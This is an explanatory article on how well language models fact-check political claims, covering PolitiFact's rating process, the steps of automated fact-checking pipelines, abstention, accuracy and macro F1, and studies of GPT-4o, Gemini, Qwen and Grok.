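# Language models as fact-checkers of political claims: accuracy, consistency and the difficulty of checking the checker

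## Political fact-checking and the use of chatbots for it

Political fact-checking means testing a factual statement by a politician, or about a policy, against the evidence and publishing the result. Journalists at specialised organisations do most of it. In the past few years, many people have begun asking chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to check such statements. These chatbots run on language models and answer within seconds or minutes. It is still an open question how reliable their answers are and how anyone could establish that.

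Below, "claim" means the statement of fact that someone wants checked, and "verdict" means the label the checker gives it, such as true, half true or false.

### What a professional fact-checker does

Many of the human verdicts that researchers use to test language models come from PolitiFact, an American non-profit. The newspaper now called the Tampa Bay Times started it in 2007, and the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, owns it today. According to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, its staff look for claims to check in transcripts, speeches, press releases and campaign brochures. A claim must be factual and verifiable, which rules out opinions, and the staff allow politicians some hyperbole. They prefer claims that sound wrong or misleading, that matter, and that other people are likely to repeat. They try to check claims from both parties without keeping count,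 and they check the party in power more often.

The reporter then asks the speaker for the basis of the claim. Next, the reporter looks for earlier fact-checks, searches the web and databases, and interviews experts. The reporter also consults the original documents wherever possible, because PolitiFact does not accept a second-hand account as sufficient. The finished article lists its sources so that readers can judge the ruling for themselves.

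WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a copy of PolitiFact's rules on a North Carolina broadcaster's site, describes how PolitiFact chooses a rating. The reporter proposes one and agrees on it with an editor, and then two more editors join them. The group asks whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact rated similar statements in the past. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide. The burden of proof is on the speaker, so a claim can get a poor rating even if no one has proved the opposite. The editors also judge the statement by what people knew when the speaker made it, which may differ from what a search would find a year later.

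PolitiFact uses six labels. The right-hand column below shows how often each one appears among the 96 checks on the scorecard of its *2026 Midterms* page. The page covers claims from that year's congressional and state campaigns.

| Label | Meaning | Checks, 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 4 |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | 10 |
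| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context | 14 |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression | 24 |
| False | Not accurate | 32 |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well | 12 |

These labels form a verdict scale, which runs from true to false. The definitions don't specify where "partly accurate" becomes "an element of truth", so the editors decide case by case, guided by their past rulings. Of the 96 claims, 68 fall in the lower three labels, because journalists look for statements that sound wrong. A program that called every one of these claims false would be on the correct side of the scale 71% of the time without checking anything.

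One example of this procedure is PolitiFact's check of a claim by Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On June 5, 2026, she wrote on X that people living near large data centres had seen their electricity bills rise over five years "by as much as 267%". PolitiFact published its check, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026), a week later. The figure came from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers. These prices had risen by that much at some points on the grid near data centres. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told McCullough that wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a household bill, about 30% to 50% of the total. (If the supply part rose by 267% and the rest of the bill stayed the same, the bill would go up by 80% to 134%.) Warren's office pointed to reports by CBS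 News and Fortune, which had misread the Bloomberg figure in the same way.

The claim still had some truth in it. According to federal data, household electricity prices had risen over five years by 42% nationally and 94% in Washington, D.C. Official bodies in Maryland and Washington had named data centres as one cause. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False.

A month later PolitiFact also gave a "Mostly False" rating to President Trump's claim that the AI industry needs more energy than the whole country now produces. Jacobson (2026), in *Data centers need a lot of energy*, found no projection above about a quarter of national electricity. Warren had applied a correct figure to the wrong quantity, whereas Trump's figure was at least four times too high. The label does not distinguish between these errors, but most tests of language models compare only labels.

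### Language models in brief

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection is usually random, with more probable tokens more likely to be chosen, a process called sampling.

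Sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the words "This claim is" a model assigns 60% to "misleading" and 30% to "false". Someone who asked the same model ten times would get "misleading" about six times and "false" about three. Developers can reduce this randomness.

A language model's training text stops at some date, so a model whose training ended in 2025 contains nothing about Warren's post or the 2026 reports that McCullough consulted. Many products therefore connect the model to a search engine and add text from the retrieved web pages to the model's input before it answers. Some products search every time and some never do. Others search only for some questions, and the user may not notice whether a search took place. A model with search can find the federal price data. It can also find PolitiFact's article and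 repeat its verdict.

People can use the same model through several routes. In an app or on a website, the company adds its own instructions and sometimes notes from the user's earlier conversations. A social media bot adds the post and thread in which someone called on it. An application programming interface (API) lets another program send text to the model and receive the answer. The programmer can choose the model version, write the instructions and switch search on or off. Researchers often test through an API because they can submit thousands of claims and record the settings, while most of the public uses apps and bots. A test result for "Grok" or "ChatGPT" through one route may not hold for another.

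### How people use models to check claims

The simplest way to fact-check a political claim with a chatbot is to type or paste it in and ask whether it is true. The user chooses the wording, can ask a follow-up question, and is the only person who sees the answer. Outsiders therefore cannot count these conversations or score the answers for accuracy.

A user who doubts a post on X can ask about it publicly by replying with a line such as "@grok is this true?". Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, typically posts an answer underneath within seconds. The user has not stated a claim, and the post may contain several claims, a joke or a photograph, so Grok must first work out what "this" refers to.

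Organisations can also automate fact-checking with a program that feeds claims to a model one by one under fixed instructions and stores the labels. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, did this on a small scale by having a search-based model from Perplexity judge posts from 600 requests that Grok had already answered. Automated writers also contribute to Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write short notes on posts and other volunteers rate them. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that these writers produced an average of 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January.

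Large-scale checking can produce verdicts that look much like a newspaper's. Lenz (2026), a website that rates claims, gives each one a label, a score out of ten and a list of caveats. In May 2026 it checked the claim that Trump had made more statements rated False by PolitiFact than any other serving federal politician since January 2025. It rated the claim Mostly True, 7 out of 10, because the ranking was probably right but no source gave the exact count. Lenz was using the label to express doubt about the evidence, whereas PolitiFact uses it for statements that are accurate but need clarification. Anyone comparing verdicts from two checkers has to allow for such differences in what a label means.

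Most public data on how much people use chatbots for fact-checking come from X. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 1,555,275 fact-check requests in English to Grok and Perplexity's bot there between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, which implies about 479,000 in two months, or some 8,100 a day. They searched only for a few set phrases in English, so the true number must be higher. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, put the number of users at tens of thousands a day. Some of the requests are not serious; a model Wack and Warren used to sort theirs classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

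People use Grok for more than fact-checking. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from its first three months on X in 2025, and classed 17.8% as requests for verification. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges, more than any other topic. In the sample, 76.8% of users called on Grok only once, so most had no chance to learn from experience how far to trust it.

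The use of chatbots for fact-checking has grown while social media platforms have come to rely less on professional fact-checkers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and replace them with notes written by users. X relies on Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) quotes Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, who says AI-generated summaries are also undercutting fact-checkers' business. If fact-checking organisations publish less, a model that searches the web will have fewer fact-checks to find.

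Chatbots also receive a different mix of claims from the one professionals choose. X displays a community note only if it flags a post as potentially misleading, and True and Mostly True make up 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts in a count that Wack and Warren cite. By contrast, Grok answered "true" for 51.4% of the 19,042 posts on which it gave a plain true or false answer. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, but about half of what people doubt enough to ask about may be accurate. If so, a checker that leans towards "false" would mislead them more often than a test on PolitiFact's archive would suggest. Few of these people would have found help elsewhere, since only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's main sample carried a displayed note.

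### Accuracy, consistency and auditability

Researchers judge the accuracy of a model's verdict by comparing it with one from human fact-checkers, called the reference verdict, because no list of true answers exists. Every accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with particular people, and professional fact-checkers do not always agree with one another.

A system is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time someone submits the same claim. Each submission, together with its answer, is a run. In ten runs of Warren's claim, which PolitiFact rated Mostly False, a checker that returned Half True every time would be consistent but never match PolitiFact. Another might return Mostly False five times and neighbouring labels the other five. It would match half the time, but someone who asked only once couldn't tell whether their verdict was a match. An average score can hide differences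 in consistency. A system that is right in every run on half the claims and wrong in every run on the rest would score 50%, as would one that is right in half the runs of each claim.

A fact-check is auditable if outsiders can check the basis for its verdict. A reader who doubts the Warren ruling can look up the Bloomberg article, repeat the query to the federal database, and write to the two experts McCullough names. When PolitiFact put a newer estimate into its article on Trump's claim, it added a dated notice and stated that the rating had not changed. Grok's replies give readers much less to check. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

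A chatbot's link to a source does not show which version of the model produced the verdict, what instructions the company had given it, or which other pages the search returned. The company can change any of these from one week to the next without telling the user, so a score from a test in spring may be for a system that is no longer available by autumn.

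## The steps from a claim to an automated verdict

A chatbot can judge a claim in a single step, using only what it learned in training. Programs built for fact-checking usually restate the claim, write search queries, fetch documents from the web or a stored collection (retrieval), select passages for a model to read, and ask the model for a verdict. Fixed rules may then override that verdict. An error at an early step can carry over into later ones, and *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own pipeline. One claim such a program might check is Elizabeth Warren's post about electricity bills near data centres, which PolitiFact rated Mostly False.

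### Restating the claim

The program must first turn a post, speech or article into a sentence that someone could check without having seen the original. Warren's post might become "Electricity bills for people living near large data centres in the United States have risen over five years by as much as 267%", stored with her name and the date, June 5, 2026. Small changes in wording can change the verdict. If the program wrote "electricity prices" instead of "electricity bills", the sentence would be close to what Bloomberg found for wholesale prices, and a model could reasonably call it true.

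*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives detailed rules for this step. It presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already checked. Paid annotators were told to rewrite a claim only as far as necessary. They rewrote "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" to refer to Nigeria, because the speaker was running for president there. A claim that half of Israel's population had been vaccinated needed only its date added. The annotators split a claim with two independent parts into two claims. If a claim was too vague to check, such as one that Amazon was hurting American towns, they could use the more specific version that the fact-checker had investigated.

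The annotators could read the finished fact-check when they restated a claim, whereas a program has only the post. Tests that take their claims from AVeriTeC start with the restated sentences, so they don't measure errors made in restating.

Some programs also drop the speaker and the date. *Build your own content fact checker with gpt-oss-120B, Cerebras, and Parallel* (Gao, 2026), a guide on OpenAI's developer site, uses a model to split a text into claims and passes each claim along as a sentence by itself. The line about 21 million unemployed would go to the search engine without the name of a country unless the model added one.

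### Finding evidence and choosing what the model reads

The program writes one or more search queries from the restated claim. The simplest method is to search for the claim itself, but for Warren's claim this might well return the CBS News and Fortune reports that had made the same mistake, because they share its figure and many of its words. It would be better to search for what the 267% measured. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore have the model write questions about the claim, then write search queries for each question.

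Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined how much the evidence found depends on the search query. Searches based on the claim and on questions written by a model found useful evidence for 9 of 20 claims. With human annotators' questions, they would have found it for 16. The model was small and is now several years old, so current systems may do better.

The search returns a ranked list of documents or passages. Some methods rank them by the words they share with the query, others by similarity of meaning, and many systems combine the two. When this step fails, the decisive passage is usually missing from the collection or ranked too low. A search can also reveal the verdict by returning a published fact-check of the same claim. To prevent this, the AVeriTeC team limited its annotators' searches to pages from before the claim and barred them from using the fact-check itself as evidence. Even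 so, about 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

Evidence makes a large difference to the result. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists scores on 500 AVeriTeC claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 53.2% of them without evidence, while InFact, a pipeline that used the same model with a store of about 1,000 web articles per claim, was right on 72.4%. The reference verdict is "refuted" for 61% of these claims, so GPT-4o on its own did worse than a program that always gave that answer would have.

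The program then selects a few passages for the model to read, and it may leave out the one that matters. Gao's program requests six pages, with up to 8,000 characters of excerpts from each, and cuts off the combined text at 8,000 characters. One long page at the top of the list can fill that limit and leave no room for the other five. For Warren's claim, the selected text might include the Fortune report but not the federal price data, in which case a model that read it correctly would answer "true".

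### Judging the claim, and rules that override the judgement

The model that gives the verdict, often called the judge, receives the claim and the packet and returns a label, usually with an explanation and a list of sources. For Warren's claim, it would have to distinguish a wholesale price from a household bill before choosing a label. AVeriTeC's labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last label also covers true claims that mislead by leaving out context. Bills had risen, though by much less than Warren said, so one judge might return "refuted" and another "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking".

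Ordinary program code then applies rules to the model's reply. If Gao's program can't read the reply, it records the verdict as "uncertain", so a formatting error produces the same label as a lack of evidence.

The program that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested has stricter rules. Their judge fills in a form with a verdict, an assessment of each passage, an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers, and a written justification. Four rules compare these fields, and a verdict that fails any of them becomes "not enough information":

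- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher.
- A verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- If passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks whether the sources establish who said what, and when.

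One test claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge marked this passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but it put "supported" in the verdict field. Since no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

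### Where the errors arise

Pavlíček and colleagues followed 293 claims through these steps to find out where the errors began. They took 100 claims from AVeriTeC, 100 from FEVER and 93 from FEVER 2.0. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and label them as supported, refuted or without enough information. FEVER 2.0 adds claims that people wrote to be difficult for automated fact-checkers. AVeriTeC is the closest of the three to political fact-checking.

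The main system used the version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It is a small open-weights model, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. The packet held at most eight passages.

The researchers checked every claim under two conditions. In one, the program searched a small store containing only evidence the datasets' annotators had used. Almost any search finds the right passage there, so the remaining errors must come from later steps. In the other, it searched the full collections, which held 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the FEVER claims and 72,768 archived web documents for the AVeriTeC claims.

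With the small stores, a single search put the complete evidence into the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. It scored 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC, where a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66%. In 34 of the errors, a claim with a reference verdict of "supported" or "refuted" ended up as "not enough information". The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It did not decide 15 of the 33, and a rule overturned its verdict on the other 18.

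The 15 cases suggest that the judge applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did, although the researchers sorted the cases with Claude's help and call the result exploratory. When the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical website, the judge did not treat this as settling whether the event had happened. In another case, it had two counts but did not divide them to check a percentage. The stricter standard is not obviously wrong. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships.

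The rules reduced accuracy more on real-world claims than on those based on Wikipedia. On AVeriTeC, they cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The check on who said what did the most harm, withholding ten verdicts across the three datasets, seven of them correct. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria, as a report of someone's words because "states" can be a verb. Of the 24 verdicts the rules replaced in total, 14 had been wrong, but only five of those became correct.

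When the program had to search the full collections, accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The table shows where the errors arose, excluding the Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" because they have no evidence to trace.

| What went wrong | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection did not contain all the evidence | 0 | 37 |
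| The search missed evidence that was there | 0 | 28 |
| The program found the evidence but left some out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| The packet was complete but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

All 37 errors in the top row concern AVeriTeC claims. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 claims, but the collection contained all the cited pages for only 39 of them, and the judge received a passage from every cited page for only six. Another cause of the 29-point fall is that the small AVeriTeC stores held the annotators' own short answers, which are easier to use than the text of a web page.

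Almost the entire drop in accuracy on the Wikipedia claims came from the 65 labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right with the small stores and 14 with the full collection. With the full collection, it found pages about the subject and answered "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of the claims. No one checked whether those answers were justified. Judged by the labels, though, the system often gave a verdict without enough evidence, and it also declined too often to give one when it had the evidence.

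More searching did not solve the problem. The researchers tried several methods that had the model generate follow-up questions, and an agent that chose its own searches. The agent needed eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored 42% on AVeriTeC against 36% for a single search, but with only 100 claims this difference could be chance. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than the single search. The model also sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests, so gaps of a few points mean little.

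The researchers gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families, the largest with 122 billion parameters, to see whether the faults were limited to one small model. Each judge declined to rule on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims whose reference verdict was "supported" or "refuted", and the 9-billion-parameter model declined least often. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages, as in the Labor Day case. Across all ten, the rules removed a correct verdict 57 times and produced a correct one 22 times.

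This makes it unlikely that the faults are specific to one model. The judges may still have been right to decline, since the researchers did not check whether these packets held all the evidence. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system. None of the ten judges was a model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, whose error rates may be quite different.

### Whether larger models or more roles help

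If the judge makes errors when it has the evidence, a developer might try a larger model, or several model calls that check one another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same group, tested both ideas on 300 AVeriTeC claims without search. For each claim, every system received the same packet, which mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims. Of the 300 claims, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 lacked enough evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence.

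The procedure with several roles is called a Tribunal. Two model calls propose quotations for or against the claim, and code checks that the quotations occur in the passages. Another call, the auditor, assesses what each quotation shows without knowing which side it was meant to support. The code then derives a verdict from the quotations that remain. If none remain, it abstains, which means it answers that there is not enough information for a verdict.

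| System | Correct, of 300 | Claims it decided | Share of those decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 9 billion, majority of five answers | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9 billion in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
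| Tribunal, Qwen 27 billion in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |

The larger Qwen model scored 10 points lower than the smaller one, mainly because it abstained far more often. One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had been sentenced to eight months in jail. The packet contained a report of the sentence that did not name them. The smaller model answered "supported" and noted that the names were missing, while the larger one answered "not enough information". The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger model followed them more literally than the annotators had followed their own standard.

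This result shows that a developer who changes the model may also change how much proof the system requires. It doesn't show that larger models are worse fact-checkers, because the researchers developed the instructions with the small model and ran all the models in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Different instructions might close the gap.

The Tribunals scored between 153 and 164, depending on which models filled the roles, and they abstained on almost half the claims. The auditor largely determined the outcome. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models had proposed the quotations. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the verdicts more reliable.

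The code caused some abstentions. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet contained figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The two Qwen models and Gemma all answered "refuted" when they judged alone. Every Tribunal abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period of the figures, and it didn't give one.

The Tribunal did better as a supplement to the small model. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one, and the small model's otherwise, got 195 claims right. Taking the majority of five answers from the small model got 196 right at a similar cost.

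### When a checker should decline to answer

A checker needs to be able to abstain because the evidence may not exist yet, or the search may miss it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether models abstain in such cases by removing the annotators' evidence and leaving only passages written for other claims. The smaller Qwen model abstained on 257 of the 300 claims, and the larger one on 279. If the instructions had forbidden abstention, the models would have given verdicts on all 300 claims, and a reader could not have told these verdicts from well-founded ones.

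A model that is allowed to abstain may still give a verdict when it shouldn't. The small model gave verdicts on 43 of the claims, and 27 of these matched the reference verdict, perhaps because the model remembered the answer or a passage happened to be relevant. Sometimes the link between passage and claim was plainly accidental. For example, a Tribunal refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by citing a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the code's check, and the auditor accepted it.

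PolitiFact's six-label scale has no label for missing evidence. Its editors can rate an unproven claim poorly, but only after a reporter has questioned the speaker and experts. A model that has to choose a label after a failed search has not questioned anyone. If it also rates unproven claims poorly, it may call a true claim false because the claim is new or local and little about it has appeared online.

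Too much abstention makes a checker useless and can make its score misleading. Chowdhury and colleagues tested two older small models on 150 statements, 111 of them from PolitiFact, and allowed the answer "unverifiable". Without evidence, Mistral 7B gave this answer for 78 statements and Gemini 1.5 Flash for 61. With the full pipeline, the numbers fell to 15 and 49. Professional fact-checkers had been able to reach a verdict on all 150 statements. The study's main measure of error left out the "unverifiable" answers, so a checker could score well by answering only the easy claims.

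Anyone comparing checkers therefore needs to know both how often each one decides and how often its decisions are correct. In the companion study, the small Qwen model made 153 correct decisions and 50 wrong ones, while the larger model made 118 and 28. The larger model made 22 fewer wrong decisions but also 35 fewer correct ones. It is the better choice if a wrong decision does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A newsroom that publishes verdicts on politicians under its own name may well judge wrong decisions to be that harmful.

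## How often models match published fact-checks

A model that usually matches the verdicts of professional fact-checkers may still be a poor checker, because fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true". Wack and Warren examined 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that 8% were "true". The share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024, so a test built from recent fact-checks will contain very few true claims.

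### Accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of claims on which a model's verdict matches the reference verdict. Suppose fact-checkers have rated 90 of 100 claims false and 10 true. Checker A rates nearly every claim false and gets all 90 false claims right but only 2 of the true ones, for an accuracy of 92%. Checker B gets 81 of the false claims and 9 of the true ones right, for an accuracy of 90%. Checker A has the higher accuracy even though it gets four out of five true claims wrong.

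Macro F1 reverses the ranking because it scores each label separately, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the claims with a given reference verdict that the checker labelled correctly, so A's recall for true claims is 2 out of 10. Precision is the share of a checker's uses of a label that were correct. B called 18 claims true and was right about 9 of them, so its precision for "true" is 0.5. The F1 score for a label combines the two:

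F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the labels, counting each label equally, however few claims it has.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| "False": precision | 90/98 = 0.92 | 81/82 = 0.99 |
| "False": recall | 90/90 = 1.00 | 81/90 = 0.90 |
| "False": F1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
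| "True": precision | 2/2 = 1.00 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| "True": recall | 2/10 = 0.20 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| "True": F1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% |

If 90% of the claims in a test set were false, a checker that answered "false" every time would have an accuracy of 90% but a macro F1 of only 0.47, because its F1 for "true" would be zero.

Neither measure reflects how far off a wrong label is. On PolitiFact's scale, a model that answers False when the editors chose Pants on Fire loses as much credit as one that answers True.

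### Tests on PolitiFact's archive

In an early test, Abels (*Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, 2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, which had no web access, to rate 40 claims that PolitiFact had checked. ChatGPT's rating matched PolitiFact's half the time, and it sometimes gave two different ratings for the same question.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues ran a far larger test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive, which they collected from 2007 to October 2024. Each model received the claim, the name of the person or source behind it, and PolitiFact's definitions of its six labels. It could also answer "not enough information", which counted as a miss for the correct label. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness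 of a model's word choices, to zero. All 15 models predate GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

Matching PolitiFact's verdicts is much harder with six labels than with two. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of the verdicts when the researchers reduced them to true or false. On the full scale, it correctly labelled 10% of the True claims and 47% of the Mostly True ones.

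The table shows macro F1 for most of the models under four conditions. In the search columns, the scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini come from separate versions that OpenAI built for web search. The "summaries" are short accounts of PolitiFact's own articles, six for each claim.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Summaries and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
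| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

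From memory alone, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the claims False, so a program that always answered "False" would have been right 31% of the time. Eight of the nine standard models were less accurate than that, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 32%, was about as accurate. The models were not simply guessing, since the same program would have a macro F1 of only 0.08. But they clearly could not recall the verdicts, even though PolitiFact's articles had been on the open web for years and were probably in much of the training text.

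Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did little better. Three of the four beat the standard models the researchers paired them with, by 0.06 on average. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 0.03 lower than its counterpart. This would make sense if the main obstacle was missing facts, since extra reasoning steps cannot supply a fact the model lacks, such as the size of an electricity bill five years ago.

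Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, while both Gemini models got slightly worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking gave none. DeVerna and colleagues think the Gemini models had trouble retrieving useful pages. Web search systems differ greatly, so a result for one company's search does not carry over to another's.

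The search version of GPT-4o included at least one link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% of all answers it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 63% and 44%. Both models cited PolitiFact most often and also relied on FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and government sites. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, though the mix leaned left politically.

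The largest gains came from giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarize each article in one paragraph, producing 24,451 summaries. For each claim, a program found the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in meaning and added them to the model's input. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.90, the best result for a standard model, and its search version reached 0.92 with summaries. Across models and settings, macro F1 increased by 233% on average. Adding live search to the summaries did not always help. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with summaries alone and 0.81 with both.

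### Finding a published check and making a new one

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and GPT-3.5's input had also included the verdict when it wrote the summary. The program placed the summary of the right article among the top three for 96% of the claims and among the top six for 98%. A model could get almost every claim right by finding the summary about the same claim and copying its verdict. The score of 0.90 therefore mostly measures how well a model can find and copy a verdict that PolitiFact's reporters had already reached.

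Copying still takes some ability, since the smallest Llama model labelled only 41% of the claims correctly when given six summaries. The stronger models made most of their mistakes at the bottom of the scale. With search and summaries, GPT-4o matched only 64% of PolitiFact's Pants on Fire verdicts, but at least 93% of its verdicts for each of the other five labels. It probably called most of the remaining Pants on Fire claims False, an error that would matter little to most readers.

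DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models reason well enough and are limited mainly by access to the right information. Their experiment can't separate reasoning from access, because the information given to the models included PolitiFact's conclusions. Testing the models' reasoning would require giving them the evidence that PolitiFact's reporters gathered, but not the reporters' interpretation of it.

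Tests that come closer to this show smaller gains. On the AVeriTeC claims, GPT-4o improved by 19 percentage points when a pipeline gave it ordinary web articles. In the PolitiFact test, the summaries raised its accuracy by 59 points, from 27% to 86%. AVeriTeC has four labels instead of six, and GPT-4o started from a higher score there, so it had less room to improve. Still, a difference this large suggests that the ready-made verdicts accounted for much of the gain in the PolitiFact test.

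GPT-4o's result with web search has the same weakness, because PolitiFact had published its verdict on every claim before the test began and nothing prevented the model from reading it. GPT-4o linked to the matching article in 46% of its answers, but it may have seen the verdict more often than that, since a model can read a page without citing it or find the verdict repeated on another site. The score of 0.76 combines claims where GPT-4o found PolitiFact's verdict with claims where it worked from other evidence, and it may have done much worse on the second group.

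Finding a published check is useful because politicians repeat their claims. Given a link, the reader can open the article and see whether it covers the same statement. If a chatbot answered a question about Warren's 267% with PolitiFact's article, the user would get the economist's explanation of wholesale prices as well as the label. But a model's success at finding published checks is weak evidence of how it would judge a claim that nobody has checked yet.

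In the PolitiFact test, the program failed to retrieve the right article for about 3% of the claims. The models were instructed to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were not relevant, but in these cases they often gave a verdict anyway. Many of their abstentions came on claims for which they did have the right summary. A system built on a database of fact-checks needs to recognise when a claim is not in it, and these models did that poorly.

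### Grok and Perplexity on X

Users ask bots on X to check messier material than the sentences in PolitiFact's archive. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after its launch on X.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot. They counted 1,671,841 requests in the February version of the paper and later revised the total to about 1.56 million. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

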